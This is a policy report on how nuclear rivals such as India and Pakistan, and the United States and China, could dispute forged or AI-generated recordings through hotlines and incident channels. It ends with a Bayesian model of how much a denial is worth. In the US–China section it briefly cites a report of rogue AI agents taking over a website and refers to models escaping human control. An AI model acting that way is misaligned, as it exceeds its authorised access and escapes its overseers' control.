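| UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The list did not include a hotline, a notification measure or anything on synthetic media. Incident reporting appeared only as a possible topic for the Track II exchanges. In the discussion, delegates also suggested a way for states to signal that an AI system had behaved unexpectedly, but that would cover a government's own accidents, not forgeries by third parties.

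For nuclear rivals, the most useful result is the strong score for regular military talks. Officers who already meet to discuss dangerous scenarios could also discuss forged orders without a new agreement. A promise never to make fakes of a rival's nuclear commanders would probably belong among the principles for high-risk uses, which had the highest impact score. Delegates found those principles slightly less acceptable, and Puscas suggests this may be because they imply a political commitment and talks do not.

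This evidence is thin, because gaps of a tenth or two mean little in a group of unknown size, and a diplomat who likes an idea in general may not want it with his own country's enemy. The dislike of new institutions is clearer. Puscas thinks that some states feared new bodies would duplicate existing work and that small delegations lacked the staff for them, and one participant warned of "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". A measure for fakes would therefore have a better chance as an addition to an existing channel.

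### What became of the 2023 workshop's ideas

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop for people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. In the proceedings, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) list the measures that participants recommended, including crisis hotlines, incident sharing, and content provenance and watermarks. Most of the other measures, such as shared safety tests, concern the AI models themselves.

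The proceedings also describe two kinds of fake that would be harder to dispute than a single clip. One is an interactive deepfake that pauses when the other person speaks and can carry on a conversation. The other is a series of fakes, released over weeks between real events, that together create a believable false history. A government could disprove one clip and still face others that seem to confirm it.

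Participants wanted competing states to set up crisis lines for AI, but knew that calls might go unanswered. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023, China's military refused a call from the American defence secretary. One researcher attributed the refusal to Chinese officers' fear of being blamed for a mistake or for bringing bad news to their superiors. According to the proceedings, when there are three major military powers, one might also exploit crisis messages between the other two.

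The United States and China have since discussed an incident channel for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has promoted CATALINK, a system that would give the leaders of all nuclear-armed states a simple messaging device and a network designed to keep working when others fail. CATALINK is still a blueprint and has support from the Swiss and German governments.

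The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes an exercise the institute ran in Geneva in February 2026 with diplomats, policy experts and technologists. The players led four fictional nuclear-armed countries whose internet and secure military lines had failed after damage to undersea cables. As the failures multiplied, they found it harder to tell deliberate deception from a technical fault. Some tried to communicate through social media and public addresses, which the others distrusted. Messages through intermediaries were easier to authenticate but could take too long.

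These findings are preliminary and come from one exercise, whose organiser was promoting a system that would solve the problem it exposed. Still, the players' confusion is a warning for anyone who plans to deny a fake. If a rival's hotline is down when a fake clip appears, officials may think the silence is part of the plot.

Incident sharing has progressed less. The idea comes from fields such as aviation, where people report near misses so that others can learn from them. In 2023 the participants could not settle what would count as an AI incident, why a state would join, or how others could verify its reports. Public databases of AI incidents already existed, drawn mostly from journalists' investigations. One entry covered a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that reportedly made share prices dip. Participants proposed a similar database for international security, but governments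 do not seem to have built one.

Provenance records and watermarks are now in use, though still unevenly. One suggestion in the proceedings, well suited to a crisis, is that a state can commit on its own to using these tools in its diplomatic and security work. This is the easiest of the three ideas to start, because a government can sign its generals' public briefings without its rival's consent.

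### Codes and fingerprints on the hotline

Steins, writing for the same institute in May 2025, described how a crisis line could resist impostors. He wants a neutral working group of nuclear states, non-nuclear states and technical experts to draft voluntary rules for hotlines. He suggests launching it alongside a meeting such as the Munich Security Conference. The rules would commit governments to answering at any hour, avoiding escalatory messages and checking identities in an agreed way.

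In the second part, which is technical, each crisis device would scan the sender's voice, fingerprint, eye or face and transmit only if the scan matched. The sender could also choose from preset codes with fixed meanings, such as "No launch detected". Two rivals could add a code for "this recording is false". These codes might save a lot of time, since drafting, translation and argument took up most of each exchange between Johnson and Kosygin in 1967.

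By Steins's own ratings, voiceprints would be easy to adopt across countries but carry a high risk of misuse. Eye scans are the most secure and the least open to misuse, but harder for states to share. Fingerprints are a reasonable compromise, with medium to high security and a fairly low risk of misuse.

Biometrics can be forged, and these measures are needed because voices can be cloned. The obvious response is to leave out voiceprints and combine another scan with a secret key, which, unlike a fingerprint, can be replaced if an enemy steals it. Participants in Geneva recommended cryptographic authentication of every message, which the one-time tapes of 1963 had already provided in a simpler form.

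A harder problem is who checks the scan. If a Pakistani device scans the eye of Pakistan's DGMO when he sends a message to New Delhi, India has to trust Pakistani equipment. If India does the checking, it needs a copy of his eye scan, which Pakistan would be unlikely to hand over. Steins acknowledges that rivals may find such checks intrusive. Keys avoid most of these problems, since each side can verify a signature without knowing anything about the other's DGMO.

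His scheme would take effect when someone sends a message, and each government would presumably run its own devices. It would not cover recordings that circulate elsewhere. Even if a perfect identity check proved that a real Pakistani general had denied the order, India would still have to decide whether he was lying.

### Proposals for India and Pakistan

Anum Khan, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS) in Islamabad, begins CISS's *Generative AI and Deterrence Stability* with a scenario set in May 2028. An Indian commander receives an AI-generated message, apparently from a senior general, saying that Pakistan has launched a preemptive strike. With only minutes to decide, the commanders retaliate, and a nuclear war follows. In her second version, the commander asks for a check over the hotline. India's prime minister calls Pakistan's, who says the story is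 fake news, and India does not retaliate.

Khan proposes that the two countries set up AI incident reporting and mitigation centres to counter false alarms, but does not say who would staff them, what would count as an incident or how fast they would have to respond. The peaceful ending of her scenario also depends on an unsupported denial, which a Pakistani prime minister would give even after ordering a launch. India could have exposed the forged order without Pakistan's help by checking with the Indian general who supposedly gave it. Khan also recommends that each country secure its own strategic communications, which would help more in her scenario than the centres would.

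In a more detailed proposal, published in Modern Diplomacy in July 2025, Mirza calls for a digital crisis mechanism with hotlines for reporting suspicious deepfakes, joint fact-checking and shared technical standards. A report of a suspicious clip would activate the mechanism. She would build it into the military hotline and the foreign offices' contact points, but thinks it would work better inside a third body such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation or the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which both countries belong.

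Mirza sets no deadline for a reply and does not say what happens if the two teams of fact-checkers disagree. She suggests that the countries share or connect to Vastav AI, an Indian system for countering deepfakes. Pakistani officials would have good reason to distrust Indian software's verdict on a recording of a Pakistani general. The atomic agency could help by commenting on a rumour of a radiation leak, as it did in May 2025, but it has no special expertise in identifying generals' voices.

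Another CISS researcher, Shahwana Binte Sohail, argued in August 2026 that the two countries should update their existing confidence-building measures with common protocols for identifying synthetic media. She also called for a verification cell in Pakistan's cyber command that could confirm or challenge a clip within minutes. Pakistan could set up the cell alone, and any joint arrangement would need it, because a government has to know what its own officers said before it can tell a rival. A few minutes may be enough to find the officer in the clip and ask him, but not to reach a forensic verdict on an unfamiliar audio file, given how often detectors fail.

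In July 2025 South Asian Voices, an online magazine linked to the Stimson Center, published a call for "AI disinformation watchdogs", run by two or more governments, that would flag AI-generated content in real time. Whoever appointed the watchdogs would decide what counted as disinformation, and the article warns that governments could use such rules for censorship. That warning deserves some weight, because India and Pakistan had each blocked media from the other country during their fighting two months earlier.

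Sahar Khan's *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026), a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, addresses the narrower problem of drones that cross the border between India and Pakistan. It proposes a dedicated channel between the two countries, with agreed procedures for working out whose drones they are. After an incident, the two militaries would quickly tell each other which systems had fired and what had been spoofed or misidentified. The trigger is a physical event that both sides can usually see. Such a channel could have been used for the stray Indian drone of May 2025.

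Her plan covers false radar tracks and deceptive signals but not fabricated speeches or orders. However, the "pause-and-verify" rule she proposes for each military's automated air defences would be easy to adapt to fabricated recordings. It would require operators to get a second confirmation before widening the range of targets during an ambiguous alert. A similar rule could stop officers from raising an alert because of a recording alone, and either country could adopt it without the other's agreement.

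### The Indian side, and Track II

Proposals for a joint mechanism come mostly from Islamabad or from analysts in the United States, and an Indian plan for settling disputed recordings with Pakistan is harder to find. India has worked on the problem at home, with Vastav AI and, according to Sohail, a proposal for a separate law on digital offences that include deepfakes. At the UN, it has proposed a global portal for cooperation on cyber security.

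Anum Khan, a Pakistani analyst, says that India has no appetite for confidence-building measures or dialogue. Her article also accuses India of false flag operations, so her view may be partisan, but India's fear of inspections in 1988 and its refusal of wider talks in 2025 partly support it. India will probably reject a proposal that looks like a way to bring in inspectors, mediators or a wider dialogue, even if its technical parts are sensible.

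That is a serious difficulty for the plan from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Cooperative Technology Solutions for India-Pakistan Leveraging Structured Confidence Building Measures*, Caskey, Hollis and colleagues (2025) propose placing sensors in contested areas such as the Siachen Glacier and sending the data to India, Pakistan and the United States. If fighting threatened to turn nuclear, they suggest the United States could share intelligence about each side's activities, much as it did with Ukraine before the Russian invasion.

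Although the Sandia paper does not address synthetic media, its last idea would suit a faked nuclear alert better than most proposals that do. An American official could tell New Delhi that satellites showed Pakistan's launchers still in their garrisons. India would then have evidence from a source other than the accused country, as Kosygin did from his own ships in 1967. But India would have to accept an American role in a dispute it insists on handling bilaterally, and trust what Washington chose to show it.

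Both Mirza and the Sandia team recommend Track II talks. Mirza would invite security scholars, technologists and AI ethicists from both countries to work on labels for deepfakes, joint monitoring and public alerts. Caskey and colleagues note that such talks often lack formal authority and may struggle to produce agreements. That may be tolerable for synthetic media, since retired officers and engineers could draft a denial form or test a detector without committing anyone. The informal meetings that still take place do not seem to have produced a published plan on the subject.

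### A treaty on labels

Sophie Kent, a cadet at the US Air Force Academy, proposes a much broader measure in Modern Diplomacy's *Countering AI-Driven Disinformation*. Her Synthetic Media Disclosure Agreement would require a standard label on all AI-generated or AI-altered media meant for the public. Each state would pass laws to punish officials, contractors and private individuals in positions of influence who spread such media without a label. States that failed to pass these laws would face diplomatic pressure, sanctions or tariffs. Kent uses the Geneva Conventions as a model because they hold individual soldiers responsible for violations.

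National courts would handle most of the enforcement, and a case would begin only after someone had spread an unlabelled fake, which is far too late for a crisis. The agreement would also do little about forgers nobody can identify, or about old footage with a new date, which needs no AI. Kent concedes that some states may refuse to join and hopes that monitoring and credible penalties will help. Her plan might reduce the everyday supply of fakes, and it would give governments a shared rule to cite, but it would not help an official find out the same day whether an enemy general gave an order.

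### The UN's directory of cyber contacts

The Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, a similar arrangement already in operation, lists officials whom other governments can contact directly about a cyber incident. A UN expert report first mentioned national contact points in 2013, another proposed a directory in 2015, and states agreed to create it in 2022. It opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. By October 2025 more than 120 states had joined, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

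The UN's disarmament office tests the directory by emailing the contacts and asking them to reply within 24 hours. It ran the first of these "ping" tests in June 2024. UNIDIR (2023) had recommended that the directory's manager regularly ask states for updated details, since contact lists go out of date as officials change jobs. In March 2025 the contacts took part in their first simulation exercise. Published accounts cover tests and exercises rather than real incidents, so it is hard to judge how the directory would perform in a crisis.

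Agreement came in small steps. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, recounts that early ideas for tests and exercises won little support until delegates presented them as ways to make the directory work. India presented its portal in the same session in which Pakistan supported cooperation between national computer emergency teams. Two rivals might likewise find it easier to use an existing communication line to discuss disputed recordings than to negotiate a new deepfake agreement.

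The directory also shows the limits of such cooperation. Some states objected to adding real-time information sharing or a way to settle disputes, and some opposed using the directory for political judgements about another state's conduct. A government that disputes a forged order needs speed and a way to settle the matter, and its rival may well hear the complaint as an accusation. When their talks ended in July 2025, the states had also not agreed on a standard message like the fixed notices that Washington and Moscow exchange, although the disarmament office had circulated an example that March.

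Twenty-four hours is a reasonable target for checking a contact list but far too slow for responding to a clip like the fake Chaudhry briefing. The European Union describes the directory as a tool for states that have no other direct means of contact, but India and Pakistan have such means, as do the United States and Russia. Vanuatu, whose few officials have to run many such channels at once, made a point in a United Nations debate that is more useful to rivals. Its delegate said that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used", not from the number of channels.

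### Will anyone use them?

All the hotline proposals assume that somebody will answer. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told the Geneva workshop that even the most resilient military line will fail if one party hesitates to respond. He said it would help to have relationships that exist before the crisis and spokespeople with authority to speak. A denial that both governments had approved in advance would supply some of that authority, as prior agreement did for the US–Russian treaty notices of 2022.

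This reply only moves the political decision to peacetime, when some governments still will not make it. Steins reports that a Chinese paper on nuclear risk reduction supports better communication only after the wider security situation improves, and that Russia has echoed the argument. Sahar Khan says her measures "do not require deep trust", only a recognition that both sides are vulnerable. That seems right for India and Pakistan, whose generals already talk every week, but is less convincing for the United States and China, which have no comparable habit.

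Another objection is that governments that make fakes will not report them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites Polina Sinovets, who argues that President Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in 2022, the year of Moscow's "dirty bomb" campaign. Shoker and colleagues observe that states favor technologies whose misuse is hard to trace. There is a precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members are supposed to report on their laboratories and research each year. Puscas found their reports scant and inconsistent, and attributed this more to unwillingness than to lack of staff.

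The objection defeats any scheme that requires governments to confess, but it is much weaker against one in which the victim reports the forgery. A government whose general appears in a forged recording has a strong reason to say so at once, whoever made it. The rival only has to receive the denial and look at the evidence, which it can do without admitting anything.

A rival that made the fake itself would ignore the victim's denial, but it would already know the recording was false. The danger in that case is that the rival uses the forgery as a pretext, which no channel between the two governments can prevent. A government can also lie by reporting a genuine leak as a forgery. A denial channel is most useful when the forger works for neither government, like the prisoner who reportedly telephoned President Zardari in 2008, because both sides then want to find out what happened.

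## Government commitments: the United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. No other pair of nuclear rivals seems to have come as close to having an official channel of this kind. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was open or who would answer it.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

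The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

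The clearest result came in November 2024 in Lima, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Until the talks of 2026, this was the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The statement rules out a machine that launches on its own, but a president could comply with it and still order a strike after being deceived by a deepfake.

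The Geneva channel and the State Department post that helped lead it did not survive the change of American administration in January 2025. The Asia Society attributes the channel's end mainly to how the Americans staffed it. The Washington–Moscow centres have outlasted many changes of president, probably in part because permanent duty officers run them.

The two governments did not talk officially about AI again for more than two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, and on 19 May a Chinese spokesman announced, without giving an agenda, that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary,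 said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents. The two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

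### Two texts of one agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House published its account of the results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | The White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
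|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but the Chinese text keeps the ordinary term. The difference could matter for forgeries if the two terms mean different things. An official could then dismiss a complaint about a cheap voice-cloning program on the grounds that it isn't super intelligence, though he couldn't deny that it is AI.

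The two governments' clauses on the channel match almost word for word, and neither defines an incident. Neither government committed to sending notices or answering them. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they don't limit either country's AI and include no means of enforcement or verification. As a confidence-building measure, the agreement is less specific than the American–Soviet one of 1971, which listed the events that required notice.

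### Who would answer, and how fast

Bessent led the channel for the United States. As of late September, China had not clearly assigned him a counterpart, according to Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026). Economic officials have conducted the talks on both sides so far. They may be well placed to discuss a model that breaks into a bank, but a warning about a forged military order would have to pass from a finance ministry to a command post. In 1995, the Russian government failed to pass notice of a Norwegian research rocket along a similar route.

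At the September talks, the Americans proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. According to Wang, the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether a threat is serious, and China did not want Washington to set the threshold alone. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

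The examples officials and reporters gave point to models that escape human control. Bessent spoke of a line for dangers such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Shortly before the talks, Reuters had reported, in a story carried by ThePrint, that a swarm of rogue OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a noticeboard for other agents. Washington was also worried about a future Chinese model that could conduct cyberattacks.

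No published text sets a time limit for a notice or a reply. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists deadlines among the unsettled matters, along with which incidents to report, what data to share and what should happen to a side that fails to report. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time was short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

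### November in Shenzhen

On 10 November, a week before he left for China, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed that the countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

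He gave no details of the design. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

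Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer communication on the security risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on superintelligence, among other things. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor the incident channel.

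The American account goes further. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to major military action in general. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not refer to armies. Neither side had explained how the understanding would work when *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described it on 28 November.

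It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session since. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, or both governments may have treated the leaders' conversation as a substitute for the round. Either way, they published no decision on the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

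### Would a forged order count?

Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, a recording spreads in which a Chinese missile commander seems to order his launchers out of their garrisons. An unknown person made it with a voice-cloning program, and Beijing wants to tell Washington that it is fake.

Read literally, the term "AI incidents" covers a dangerous fake made with AI, so Beijing could use the channel for one. Public databases of AI incidents already include fake pictures.

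The channel Bessent describes fits this case much less well. In his account, each government would quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. China would have no such warning to give, because there is no evidence that a Chinese model made the recording. If the forger used an American program, the duty to warn would fall on Washington, which does not know who made the clip. Beijing knows the general never gave the order, but under this reading it has no reason to call.

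The word "AI" would also exclude dangerous hoaxes made by other means. The man who fooled several European mayors in 2022 probably used re-edited video, and the hoax caller who alarmed Pakistan in 2008 used a telephone. During a crisis, nobody would know at first how a fake had been made, so officials who insisted on proof of AI would have to wait for a forensic finding before they could send the message.

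The near-boarding of a Chinese ship in spring 2026 would qualify more easily, since the error apparently came from a model that an American analyst was using. CNN broke the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks, and Wang suggests a connection. Neither government has linked the two, and the timing is weak evidence, since Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue. Notifying a rival of one's own incident would also demand a lot. In this case, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that it had almost sent commandos aboard a Chinese vessel by mistake. The Pentagon did not comment even after the story came out.

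### The call China declined

The AI channel would join several military communication lines with a poor record. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island, American officials spent hours trying to get their Chinese counterparts to answer the telephone. The two defence ministries agreed on a dedicated telephone link in 2008.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington said it was spying, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had drifted off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defence minister, but China declined. Its defence ministry said a few days later that the Americans had acted irresponsibly by using force and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

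This public explanation differs from that of an American researcher at the 2023 workshop on AI, who thought that Chinese officers feared blame. Both may be true, because if Chinese leaders think the other side must earn a call, a junior officer has good reason not to answer one on his own initiative. The refusal is an imperfect test of a crisis line, since the balloon was already in the sea and the call could no longer prevent anything. Still, the two governments were disputing a fact, as they would with a forged recording, and China chose not to discuss it.

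*Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking about AI before a crisis comes. India and Pakistan's experience supports this argument, as their militaries hold a weekly call while the hotline between their foreign secretaries sits idle.

But habit may not be enough with China, because Beijing has also closed established channels to show its anger. The two militaries had held regular talks on safety at sea since 1998, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It agreed to resume military talks only in November 2023.

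Fixed messages between duty officers might continue when meetings and ministers' calls stop, as they did between Washington and Moscow in 2022. A regular test message would be an easy way to find out, because it would have no content for either side to withhold in protest. China could refuse to exchange test messages too, but the United States would then at least learn before a crisis that the channel didn't work.

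At the September summit, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This commitment appears in the Chinese text after the eight numbered points, separately from AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes it as an agreement to speed up existing work.

### A wider channel or a narrow one

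The simplest argument for widening the AI channel to cover forgeries is that it already exists, at least on paper, and its wording leaves room for them. Washington and Moscow did much the same in 2013, when they added cyber notices to an existing channel. Reports of forgeries would also put the channel to some use, because a government is more willing to report a fake of its own general than to report that it has lost control of its own AI model.

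Among Chinese scholars, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposes that the two countries exchange methods of detecting deepfakes and of recording where content came from. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists deepfakes among the cross-border risks they could assess together. Neither proposes a communication line for disputing a particular clip, but shared methods would make such a line more useful.

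Cai also wants a limited agenda, and she says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States has written alone. That is one reason to keep the agenda narrow. Another is that the two governments have not yet agreed on what counts as a serious incident when a model escapes, and a false recording is harder to define. A second argument over definitions could delay the channel for both model escapes and false recordings.

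The bigger risk is political because, as Lonergan notes, China sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. If the channel covered false content in general, it could soon fill with Chinese complaints about satirical videos of Xi, which no American administration could order off the internet. American officials would then stop reading the messages carefully and could miss a denial of a forged launch order.

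The case for a narrow AI channel is stronger, provided that another channel covers forged orders. The military memorandum is the better place for them because its subject is crisis communication, its users would be officers who can judge an alert, and a paragraph on false recordings of commanders would not have to mention AI. The two sides have apparently not finished the memorandum, so they could still add that paragraph. But the lines China has shut in the past are military ones. If both channels open, a government that finds the military line closed could try the AI one, and it would help if the two sides had agreed beforehand in the AI dialogue to allow such messages.

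### The UN and the summits

China and the United States also disagree about where rules for AI should come from. On 28 September a Chinese spokesman repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The same week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Other nuclear powers are therefore unlikely to join the bilateral dialogue soon.

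The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views but did not create any channel for communication between governments.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. The United States, China and Pakistan endorsed the first summit's call to action, but India did not. In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty states, including the United States and Pakistan, endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", but China and India declined. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

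The Seoul blueprint comes closest to addressing synthetic media. It calls for human involvement in both "informing" and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons, so it covers the evidence a leader sees, not only the final order. But it concerns how states use AI in their own forces, so it does not cover a forged order from an unknown third party.

Pakistan has generally wanted new international rules on military AI, including a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. India voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 because it preferred the existing weapons talks in Geneva. The two countries differ in the same way in their dealings with each other.

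## Analysis: a procedure for disputing a fabricated recording between rivals

Most nuclear rivals already have a direct line that could carry a denial within minutes, but getting the other side to believe the denial is harder. Economists and political scientists have studied when a listener should believe a claim that is as easy to make when false as when true, and their answer shapes what a procedure for disputing fakes has to contain.

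### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which the sender knows a fact that the listener needs before taking an action that affects them both. The sender reports only a range that contains the fact, as a government might admit to "heightened readiness" without giving the level. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the listener can learn. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same outcome, but the listener should ignore the message if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

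Two nuclear rivals could have nearly the same interest in revealing the truth, or nearly opposite interests. Both countries want India to know if Pakistan has not raised its alert level, but if Pakistan has raised it secretly, only India wants the truth known.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon considers why German leaders in 1914 did not just ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. He answers that states have reasons to misrepresent their strength and their willingness to fight. In his model, one state decides how much territory to grab, and the other can first announce what it would fight for. If making the announcement has no consequences of its own, it does not change how much the first state grabs. The second state would make whichever announcement led to the smallest grab, whether or not it was willing to fight, so the announcement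 carries no information. A bare denial of an alert is uninformative for the same reason.

An announcement is informative when a liar would have too much to lose by making it. Fearon lists five common ways for a state to make its announcements credible in this way: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing an alliance, supporting troops abroad, and making a public commitment that would hurt its leaders at home if it proved false. Most of these would be terrible replies to a fake because they show resolve, and a government disputing a fake needs to show restraint. Mobilising troops, for example, would make it look as if it had raised its alert. It could instead leave its launchers where the rival can see them, which a government about to use them would be reluctant to do.

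Statements alone can still carry some information. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) describes a negotiation in which a less determined state will not copy the demands of a more determined one, because it could end up with a worse settlement. A denial is slightly informative in a similar way, because it would undo an alert that a government had meant as a threat.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. A good procedure would move a dispute over a recording as far as possible from cheap talk towards disclosure.

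### What a denial is worth

An Indian official hears a recording of a Pakistani commander ordering an alert and thinks it 30 per cent likely to be genuine. Pakistan would deny a genuine recording 80 per cent of the time and a fake one 98 per cent of the time. (These figures are only illustrative.) Bayes' rule gives the chance that the recording is genuine after a denial:

P(genuine | denial) = P(genuine) × P(denial | genuine) ÷ [P(genuine) × P(denial | genuine) + P(fake) × P(denial | fake)]

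= (0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.24 ÷ 0.926 ≈ 26 per cent

The denial has hardly moved him. Now let Pakistan offer evidence of a kind that it could supply 80 per cent of the time if the recording were fake, but only 5 per cent of the time if it were genuine. The same rule gives:

(0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.015 ÷ 0.575 ≈ 3 per cent

If the official starts at 26 per cent and applies both steps, he ends at about 2 per cent. The other outcomes in the example show that silence matters too.

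| What the official observes, starting from 30 per cent | Chance that the recording is genuine |
|---|---|
| Pakistan denies it | 26% |
| Pakistan does not deny it | 81% |
| Pakistan supplies the evidence | 3% |
| India asks for the evidence and Pakistan supplies none | 67% |

A government should therefore always deny a fake, even though a denial is weak evidence, because silence looks so bad. In the last row, an innocent Pakistan fails to produce the evidence one time in five, and the official then thinks it is probably guilty. A right to ask for proof therefore helps innocent governments only if they can usually supply it.

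The result depends most on the 5 per cent chance that a guilty government could produce the same evidence. If that chance were 30 per cent, the official's final estimate of guilt would be 14 per cent. A telephone call in which the commander denied that the voice was his would barely change the estimate, because a guilty commander would deny it too. The starting estimate also matters, since an official who began at 70 per cent would still be at 13 per cent after good evidence.

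Whether a 26 per cent chance that the recording is genuine is low enough for India to stay calm depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let C be the harm from raising its alert over a fake, including the risk that Pakistan notices and responds in kind, and let L be the harm from staying calm when the recording is genuine. Raising the alert is the better choice if the chance that the recording is genuine exceeds C ÷ (C + L). If L is 20 times C, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. India would then raise its alert after a bare denial, which leaves a 26 per cent chance, but not after good evidence, which leaves 3 per cent. If L is 50 times C, the threshold is about 2 per cent, and India would raise its alert even after good evidence.

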